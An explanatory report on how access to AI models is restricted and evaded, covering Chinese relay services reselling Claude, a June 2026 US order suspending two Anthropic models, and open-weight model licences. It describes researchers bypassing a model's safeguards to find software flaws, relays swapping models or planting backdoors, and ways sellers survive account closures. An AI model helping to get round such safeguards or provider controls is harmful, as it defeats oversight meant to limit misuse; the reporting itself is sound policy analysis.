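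ISD's ten busiest sites had about five times as many visits as Indicator's ten had a few months earlier. The trade is very unlikely to have grown that fast. ISD also counted face-swapping and general editing tools, which people can misuse but which have many harmless users. Indicator's own figures give the best comparison over time, and they show that traffic to its ten sites rose by 4 percent in six months. Lawsuits and bad publicity had not visibly reduced the use of the main sites by late 2025. The British and EU bans on the tools came later, and there are no good figures on their effect yet.

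Operators have prepared for closures. Many run several domains, so customers of a closed site may only need a new address. On Telegram, ISD found at least 36 bots, automated accounts that make the images inside the app. Their descriptions often include instructions for customers in case Telegram removes the bot, and replacements appear quickly.

Some people avoid these services by running free image models on their own computers, where payment blocking and app-store rules do not affect them. ISD found 4chan users exchanging instructions for this and making images for others on request. But running a model takes a good computer and some patience, so a teenager who wants a picture of a classmate is more likely to look for an app. If the apps are hard to find and pay for, some of those pictures will probably never be made.

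## The Chinese resale market for American models

Anthropic, an American AI company, does not offer its model Claude in China, but programmers there can easily buy access to it from local relay services. These services send a customer's requests through a server abroad, so Anthropic sees the relay's location instead of the customer's. The trade gets around both American providers' exclusion of China and China's requirement that AI services register with the government.

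### Restrictions on both sides

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) confirms that the company does not allow access to its models from China. Anthropic's terms of service exclude the country because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks". Both companies set these rules themselves, whereas the US government imposed the June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models.

Chinese companies could at first use Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. A commentator in Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called this the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company.

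Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services. It also said the companies could use Claude to develop competing models, so the rule protects Anthropic's business as well as American security.

An ownership rule works only if the provider knows who the customer is. According to Chang's *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (2026), Anthropic was stepping up its efforts to detect unauthorised use in July 2026, after reports that Ant Group, ByteDance and other Chinese companies had still found indirect ways to use Claude. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) credits the Financial Times with the story.

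In April 2026, Anthropic had also begun asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. According to its help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, the checks apply to "a few use cases" and now cover businesses, which must give their registration number. Checking everyone would make evasion harder, but it would also drive away lawful customers who don't want to show identification.

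China's rules apply to the seller. A company that offers generative AI there must file its algorithm with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and its service with the CAC's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). According to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 generative AI services had filed by 31 October 2026. Another 955 apps had completed a simpler local registration for apps that use a model already on file. Apps must show users which model they run on and its filing number.

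A relay that sells Claude has no filing number to show, since Anthropic has presumably never filed a model in China, which it doesn't serve. The seller therefore can't make the business legal just by doing the paperwork. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that most small relays operate without registering and go unpunished, but that the risk grows with the size of the business.

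### Who buys, and why it is so cheap

Qian lists professors, students, hobbyists and programmers among the customers, along with companies that use the relays for internal work. Some customers resell the access to others. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarises an investigation that found customers wanted to save money, avoid geographic restrictions and, in some cases, collect a model's answers to train another model. American models also had a clear lead in programming, holding the top six places in one coding index in June 2026, according to *Leaks and backdoors* (The Star, 2026), a reprint from the South China Morning Post.

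Providers charge software developers by the token, a short piece of text. Relays commonly charge one yuan for tokens that officially cost a dollar, a discount of roughly 86 percent at about seven yuan to the dollar. Some sellers charge a tenth of the official price.

Qian gives several reasons why relays can charge so little. A flat monthly subscription can provide far more use than the same money would buy by the token, so a seller can profit by splitting one among several customers. Fraud further up the supply chain lowers some sellers' costs, though nobody knows by how much. Sellers can also cheat their customers by substituting a cheaper model or inflating the number of tokens they bill.

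Relay operators may also make money from their customers' conversations. A relay can store every request and answer, and a programmer's requests may contain a company's code and corrections to the model's mistakes. Some Chinese developers told Qian that operators offer cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit by selling these records. She could not verify how often this happens. Collections of Claude's answers circulate online without a clear source, but they may not have come from relays.

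The trade is hard to suppress by raising sellers' costs, because their prices are so low. If Anthropic closed accounts so often that relays had to triple their prices, one that now charges a tenth of the official rate would still charge only 30 percent of it. Many Chinese customers would probably pay more than the official rate, because they can't buy directly from Anthropic.

### How sellers survive account closures

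Few sellers run the whole operation. Different businesses supply the accounts, operate the relays and find the customers, so when Anthropic closes one relay's accounts, the others are unaffected. Qian writes that a replacement can be working within hours.

Pressure on hosting companies would not do much to restrict the market either. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000. The first group was spread across 457 networks, and no hosting provider had more than about 11 percent of the servers. There could be far fewer sellers than servers, since one seller can run many servers.

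The American government has mostly worried about distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. In early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April the White House warned of "industrial-scale" campaigns that used tens of thousands of accounts. Qian thinks both descriptions leave out the much larger market of ordinary customers who use the same kind of middlemen.

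Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic over eight days and received 1.4 gigabytes back. It considered this consistent with large-scale automated use but could not read the messages, so it could not tell whether anyone was distilling Claude. Programming tools would produce a similar pattern, because they often send long files of code and get back short corrections.

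### An audit of what customers received

The best evidence about the quality of these services comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. The researchers looked for relays in the code that scientists publish with their papers. In 2,113 papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects that used commercial language models through a programming interface. Of these, 21 sent requests to at least one relay. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same relay addresses, collected any new addresses from those projects, and repeated the search until they found no more.

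The researchers found 17 resale services in 187 papers, 116 of which were peer-reviewed. They excluded resellers that openly document where they send requests. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China where providers restrict access. Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers finished their own paper.

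Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three of the more popular services in depth. They bought access to eight models from each service and put the same questions to these and to the official versions. The models came from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Claude was not tested, so the results are only indirect evidence about the relays that sell it.

The largest differences were in medicine and law. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent of questions correctly on a test based on the American medical licensing exam, but only about 37 percent through each of the three relays. On a test of legal reasoning, it scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the relays. The other models lost much less accuracy, and the average drop in medicine and law across all three models was 15 to 17 points, depending on the relay.

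The researchers checked which model was answering with a fingerprinting program, which sends a fixed set of questions and compares the style of the answers with that of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model but resembled it much less closely than the official version did.

| Model advertised | Relay | Closest match |
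|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4 9B, a small open-weight model |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o, a larger model |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5, a larger model |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | An earlier DeepSeek version |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat, without the extra reasoning |

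Six of the eleven mismatches involved clearly weaker models, which fits the suspicion that sellers cheat to save money. Four involved larger or newer models, which is harder to explain as cost-cutting. Those sellers may have sent requests to whatever model they had available, or the program may have confused closely related models.

Mistakes by the program probably don't explain most of the failures. When the researchers tested it on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest ones. At that rate, it would raise fewer than one false alarm, on average, in 24 tests. But the researchers modelled the dishonest services on substitutions they had already found, so the program could do worse on unfamiliar ones.

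Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three relays, so the medical result is not evidence of model swapping, although Qian cites it as such. Qian also wrongly says that the researchers audited all 17 services. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not confirm, that the sellers were using the real model but had reduced how much it reasoned before answering, which would save money.

They also warn that a fingerprint can be evidence of a model's identity but not proof, that a mismatch does not show what the seller intended, and that sellers change suppliers without notice. Their detailed results cover only three relays over a few months.

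Paying more did not reliably protect customers. One relay charged the full official price for GPT-5, but its answers looked like those of the small GLM-4 model. Across the 24 combinations, a higher price relative to the official one did not predict better accuracy, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

### Losing the provider's protections

A customer who evades Anthropic's restriction also gives up the protections of an official account. Anthropic has a published privacy policy and can be held to its contracts, whereas an anonymous relay can keep or sell a customer's code. If the relay disappears with a customer's prepayment, the customer has little chance of a refund. People who use unlicensed gambling sites or rogue pharmacies take similar risks, but a bad answer from an AI model can be harder to notice than a missing payout.

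Relays can also mislead readers of research. A scientist who uses one may report results for GPT-5 after testing something else, and readers have no way to tell. This is especially worrying in safety research. In one test of how models respond to disguised harmful requests, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash received a harmfulness score of 0.90, while the three relays scored about 0.67. A researcher who used a relay would have concluded that the model was safer than it is.

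Relays also make it harder for the provider to stop misuse. Anthropic may see a dangerous request but not who sent it, and a person whose relay loses an account can continue through another. Qian points out that someone seeking help with a biological weapon could hide in the same way. If the relay really forwards requests to Claude, Anthropic still runs the model and can refuse to answer, so Qian goes too far when she writes that the relay operator controls how the model runs.

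### China's warning and what followed

On 8 June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main counter-espionage agency, used its official WeChat account to warn about relays. According to The Star's reprint, the ministry said that some operators stored customers' data without adequate encryption, secretly substituted cheaper models or installed backdoors on customers' computers. It advised developers to use authorised platforms.

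In the notice, the ministry listed low prices, convenient payment and a way around access restrictions among the attractions of relays, and acknowledged that they "fill a market gap", according to a translation by the newsletter Sinocism. The ministry was worried about Chinese data leaving the country, while Anthropic is worried about Chinese companies using its models. Both have reasons to want unauthorised relays closed, but the ministry did not call for all relays to close.

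In the spring, Qian had found the Chinese government not especially motivated to stop the trade, but the warning suggested that this was changing. In *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026), MLex interpreted it as a sign that Beijing was extending its scrutiny from AI developers to intermediaries. On 22 June the state-run China News Service published *AI中转站，面临整治“风暴”* ("AI relays face a clean-up 'storm'", 2026). Police reportedly also took action that summer, but the authorities do not seem to have published figures on arrests or closures.

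The trade continued regardless of police action. Team Cymru examined one group of American servers and found that more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong had connected to 304 relays there in late August. In October, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) described six relay businesses among some 30 companies in one Beijing office building, and tens of thousands of sellers nationwide. IANS was repeating a Korean newspaper's account of an investigation by The Information, so the national figure is only a rough indication.

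Prices don't seem to have risen much either. The headline of 안's (2026) October column, *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, still put them at a tenth of the official rate, as Qian had in the spring. If the police had made the business much more dangerous, sellers would probably have charged more. But nobody has published a comparable count of relays from before June, so the number of sellers may still have fallen.

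### Closing accounts and arresting sellers

Anthropic can close an account anywhere in the world without going to court. But it may not know who the seller is, and it can do little to a seller in Beijing except close more accounts. Chinese police have enforcement jurisdiction there, so they can arrest a seller with an office in Beijing even if the servers are abroad.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a relay makes $4,000 a month in profit and Anthropic closes its accounts twice a month. If each closure costs the seller $300 plus half a day's profit, the seller still makes about $3,270 a month, or $39,000 a year. If the police have a 5 percent chance of catching the seller in a given year, the seller should quit if being caught would cost more than about $780,000. If the chance rises to 30 percent, a loss of about $130,000 is enough. A prison sentence could easily seem as bad as losing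 that much, but police would have to investigate a large share of a very crowded trade to raise the chance to 30 percent.

The Chinese government could also put pressure on payment companies. Relay customers usually pay through WeChat or Alipay, which Chinese regulators, unlike Anthropic, have power over. But Zhang and colleagues found that payments often went to individuals instead of registered businesses, so the payments may look like ordinary transfers between friends. Indian banks have the same difficulty identifying deposits to offshore gambling sites.

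The government may not want to go that far while Chinese programmers depend on American models for some of their work. If it pursues only the largest sellers, customers will have to rely on smaller ones, which are harder to identify and have less of a reputation to lose if they cheat.

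## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours Anthropic had switched both off for all users worldwide. By comparison, Italy's 2023 order to OpenAI had removed ChatGPT only in Italy.

### From launch to return

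Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that used it to find and repair software flaws.

The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The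 company's older models stayed available.

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of trusted organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees. On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that had alarmed officials. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also flags more harmless programming requests than before. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious misuse, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary standard for the industry.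 Lutnick's letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The letter did not elaborate, so it is hard to tell how far these promises bind the company.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Anthropic could not have obeyed the order by geoblocking other countries. The order barred foreign nationals, which for export purposes means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Geoblocking would have cut off an American in Paris, who was allowed to use the models, and missed a French student in Boston, who was not. Checking passports would have helped, but permanent residents have foreign passports and were still entitled to use the models.

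Anthropic did not collect its users' nationality. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka notes the irony that this privacy-protecting choice left the company unable to restrict access selectively. Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company's internal software may automatically send requests to a model on behalf of foreign employees, and the provider may never learn who they are.

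Even a good nationality check would have left Anthropic exposed to penalties. If a model had 100 million users, half of them foreign nationals, and the check caught 99 percent of those, the provider would still be giving half a million people access without a licence. With that risk and no time to build a check, Anthropic had an obvious reason to switch the models off.

### Is using a model an export?

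The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. Its rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". For example, under this rule an engineer in California who shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague has exported them to China.

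BIS can immediately and privately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never on this scale.

These rules apply reasonably well to a model's weights, but Claude's users never receive the weights. They send text to a server and get text back. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have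 it.

The government could answer that access to a model eventually gives away the technology, because users can copy the model through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of copying a model from its answers probably shouldn't make access to the model one.

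*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the government a better argument. An individual answer might be controlled technology, for example if it explained how to build a cyberweapon. But most answers are not, so a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous ones.

The regulation Lutnick cited is also an odd basis for the order. It concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the order applied equally to Canadians.

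Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which left the court with much less to decide. The department did not concede that it had lacked the authority to impose the controls, so it could try to impose them again.

### The evidence and the procedure

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the technique could help make a cyberweapon work. He also said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they imposed the controls only after it refused.

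Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes the conservative approach to a possible leak of dangerous capabilities as stopping the export first and arguing about the technical merits afterward. There is a sensible case for this, because a regulator that waits for a full investigation can't take back what foreigners have learned in the meantime.

Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which found minor flaws that were already known. After two weeks of testing, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same flaws. Anthropic's first statement had left out that Fable 5 also wrote code in one case showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

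Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and had a lot of money at stake. But the tests are specific enough for others to check, while the government's public case has been mostly assertion. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says researchers at Commerce's own testing centre considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they did, it is hard to see why the old ones made an emergency ban necessary.

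Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that an is-informed letter did not require such a review. Four House members from both parties had already asked Commerce whether it had bypassed the consultation and public notice that the law requires for controls on emerging technology, and what would persuade it to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

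Some observers suspected that the June order was revenge. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The defense secretary also publicly celebrated the June order. These facts lend the suspicion some support, but the government lifted the controls in under three weeks, which would be strange if it had wanted to cripple the company.

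Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power earlier that month, with outside testing and protection against political favouritism. The US order then took two of the company's models offline without those protections.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set out a voluntary procedure and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". Under it, the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". If they do, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners" that the developer and the government choose together. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order doesn't define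 a trusted partner or say when the model may be released to everyone else.

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it to only about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the government requested this. General release followed on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved it, but a White House official disputed this: "No such permission is required or granted."

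The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the procedure is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler gave this view some support when he told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools" at its disposal if they don't follow the executive order's procedure.

A rough calculation shows why a company might give in to a mere request. OpenAI's general release came 13 days late, and Anthropic's public model was offline for about 18. If OpenAI cared only about days lost, the delay made sense if refusing carried more than a 72 percent chance of an 18-day shutdown. But OpenAI could not know that a ban would end so soon. If it feared a six-month ban, a chance of about 7 percent was enough to justify the delay.

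For a company that takes the threat seriously, the result is close to licensing, but without the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but kept it secret. Large developers may not mind, since *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* suggests that they can influence an informal process more easily than smaller rivals can.

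### Why the order worked so quickly

Anthropic's managers, most of its assets and its main business are in the United States, so the Commerce Department could threaten it with prosecution at home. The British regulator Ofcom, by contrast, could only send demands to 4chan. The models ran only on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so nobody else had a copy. Chinese relay services couldn't provide access either, because no account anywhere could reach the models.

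A hosted model is software, but its provider is a very effective chokepoint as long as the weights stay secret. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* therefore seems to go too far in arguing that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, as with goods that inspectors can count.

Still, the episode was an easy test of a home government's power. Commerce told a cooperative company to switch off two models, and anyone could verify in a minute that it had done so. An order to change how a model behaves would have been much harder to check. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, which gave it an unusually strong reason to settle quickly.

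The order did not restrict foreign models or weights that people had already downloaded. If Anthropic's tests are right, a foreign hacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have found the same flaws with Kimi K2.7 the same day. The ban could have mattered more for Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, but only a small group of partners had access to it before the order.

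### Whether a company could leave

A developer that fears such orders might want to move abroad, and The Garrison Center's opinion piece *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* urged AI companies to do so. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, written before the June order, argues that the government could easily stop them. To escape American control, a company would have to take its chips, staff, money and weights with it. Moving the chips abroad is itself an export. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a leading developer would need to move millions.

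The president could also use emergency economic powers to freeze the transactions involved. A company that abandoned its American assets and started again would still need chips from manufacturers that depend on American equipment and loans from banks that want to do business in the United States.

The argument about chips is the more convincing part. The emergency powers contain an exception for "informational materials", and according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, a model arguably qualifies, so a company might be able to challenge a ban on moving its weights. But winning that challenge would be of little use if the company had no chips to run the model on.

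No leading American developer seems to have moved abroad because of the order, and Anthropic responded by promising to cooperate more closely with the US government. But Redwood's argument applies only to companies that are already large. A founder who has not yet bought chips can start in Paris or Toronto, and researchers can leave one at a time. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would drive Chinese-born researchers back to China, but he offered no figures.

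### Governments and customers abroad

Allies were angry at being treated like adversaries. The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). A French member of the European Parliament said that the United States holds a "kill-switch" over essential technologies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody, but said Canada would be at fault if it did not "build out and diversify".

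Businesses drew a similar lesson. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote, "You can't rely on something that could be switched off" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic research group in Washington, told Axios that export controls always encourage alternative suppliers. He said the fear of losing access is "a big advantage to open models", whose weights a customer can keep.

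There is less evidence of what customers did. Alex Stamos, a security executive, said that American companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models, but he gave no count. France cited the episode when it announced it would replace the American data company Palantir with a French one, but it also had other reasons for the switch and was already moving officials off American messaging apps.

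A European supplier would protect these customers from US restrictions, but its own government could impose restrictions too. Companies can also restrict access on their own. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng complains that, before the government stepped in, Anthropic had barred developers from using Fable 5 to build competing technology.

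## Open-weight models that anyone can download

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Claude Fable 5 came back online, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3. No government can withdraw Kimi K3 as the US Commerce Department withdrew Fable 5. People who have downloaded an open-weight model don't need an account that the developer could close, and they owe no payments that a bank could refuse. If Moonshot deleted the original file, their copies would still work, and they could make more.

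The developer can't repair downloaded copies either. X could change Grok for everyone by changing the software on its own servers, but a developer of open weights can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Rules requiring models to watermark their output are also hard to enforce, because users can often remove or bypass the watermark, according to *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Users can remove safeguards too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that removing them from the newest model by Zhipu, a Chinese developer, would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies but doesn't stop Americans from downloading their models.

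A developer's own government can intervene before a model is released. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to let companies release basic models freely, to review the most advanced ones for security, and to keep the most sensitive ones inside the country. A mistaken approval would be permanent. CNAS (2026), a research group in Washington, warns that an open model that passes under poorly set criteria spreads worldwide.

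### Who still needs a host

Anyone who downloads a model still needs a computer that can hold it. The memory required depends on the number of weights, also called parameters, and is roughly

*gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.*

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. Users can round them to 8 or 4 bits, which cuts the file to about a half or a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality. Hy3, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, has almost 299 billion parameters. Willison (2026), in *tencent/Hy3*, gives its size as 598 gigabytes in full and 300 gigabytes at 8 bits.

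The table applies the formula to Muse Glimmer and Kimi K3. Meta designed Muse Glimmer for people's own computers, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Kimi K3 replaced Fable 5 at the top of a coding leaderboard within a day of its release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

| | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 2.8 trillion |
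| Memory at 16 bits | 60 GB | 5,600 GB |
| Memory at 4 bits | 15 GB | 1,400 GB |
| Hardware for the 4-bit version | A good laptop or gaming computer | At least 18 AI chips with 80 GB each |

Muse Glimmer and Kimi K3 both need some extra memory to process long texts. A student can run Muse Glimmer at home without anyone else knowing, but hardly any individual owns the hardware for Kimi K3. AI servers commonly hold eight chips, so Kimi K3 would need three servers. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the three servers would cost $60 an hour, or about $43,000 a month. A large company can afford this, but most other users will pay a host that runs the model for many customers at once.

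A government can order a cloud company on its territory to stop running Kimi K3, but that doesn't end access to the model. Any other company with enough chips can download it, and users can send their requests to hosts abroad.

Governments can also ask the sites that distribute the files to remove them. Hugging Face, an American company, runs the best-known one. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face had listed ten takedown requests from governments and companies by November 2023. Its removals that year included two voice models apparently made to imitate Xi Jinping singing. A takedown stops new downloads from one page, but users can post copies elsewhere, as they did with models from Civitai.

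### Licences that exclude Europe

Some developers have tried to use licences to keep their models out of certain countries. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* grants no rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. People in the EU may still use products that contain the models.

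The exclusion depends on where a company is based. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an American company may have engineers in its Paris office build a product on Llama 4 and may sell it throughout the EU. A French company may do neither, though its American subsidiary may do both if the French parent takes no part. The clause therefore does little to keep European consumers from using the technology, and mainly puts European developers at a disadvantage. The exclusion doesn't cover text-only models such as Llama 3.3.

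In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal AI models in the European Union because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment," according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. It still planned to release them in Britain, which had similar data protection law.

Tencent's exclusions are broader. Tencent (2025) states in its licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0, an image generator, that the agreement does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Its 2024 licence for a video model has the same wording.

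Both companies have dropped such clauses for their newest open models, though older models keep their old terms. Meta's multimodal Muse Glimmer is available under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no territorial limits. Meta also removed an EU restriction from the terms of its hosted service in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026). That month Tencent (2026) released Hy3 under Apache 2.0 for "developers worldwide". Geographical restrictions on an April preview of Hy3 had hindered its adoption, according to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*.

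### What an exclusion does for the developer

When a developer bars the use of its model in a territory, legal duties can shift to someone else. Suppose an American company builds a product on a Chinese model and sells it in the EU. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, the Chinese developer generally counts as the model's provider, even if it never dealt with anyone in Europe. If the developer clearly excluded such use, the American company becomes the provider instead, according to the law firm Freshfields. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the exception as applying when the developer explicitly excludes distribution on the EU market.

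Tencent's older licences seem to meet that description. Meta's terms for Llama fit it poorly, because they let companies outside the EU sell products in the EU that contain the models. That permission makes Llama more useful to American companies, but it may leave Meta with the provider's duties. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models also complicate the matter.

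An exclusion also gives the developer little protection from people who never accepted the licence, such as a European who objects to Meta's use of her photographs in training.

### Whether excluded users obey

Hugging Face helps enforce Meta's exclusion of EU users. Durner (*Multi-modal Llama EU availability*) found a notice on the model pages saying that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU". Someone in the EU can get around this with a virtual private network, or find a copy elsewhere, since Meta's licence lets other developers redistribute the models. Meta says it cannot see what people do with a model after they download it.

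Some users do take the exclusions seriously. In *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, ptrdvn, a European, asked Meta whether its clause covered Llama 3.3. In *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan, also a European, wondered whether to avoid Tencent's video model altogether after hearing a rumour that someone had taken down a video because of the licence. People who ask for permission in public are probably more careful than most users.

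Companies have stronger reasons than hobbyists to comply with licence terms. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) predicts that private companies will mostly comply because of the legal risk. It also notes that these licences rely on copyright and that it is unclear whether copyright protects models at all. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project that put no restrictions on its own models, doubts that such terms deter people who intend misuse.

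There seems to be no published count of how many Europeans use the excluded models. Tencent reported that daily use of Hy3 grew twenty-fold between the restricted preview in April and the full release in July, but gave no figures by country. Licences with rules on use are fairly common, covering 17.8 percent of the models surveyed in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). The lack of data on whether people follow these rules is therefore a problem beyond the excluded models, and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) calls for ways to find out.

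### Banning an app and banning weights

Governments can also restrict the people who use a model, starting with their own staff and suppliers. The 2025 restrictions on DeepSeek's app were largely about data that the app sent to China. But American companies can run DeepSeek's R1 model on servers in the United States, as Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat* pointed out. A copy run this way need not send any data to China.

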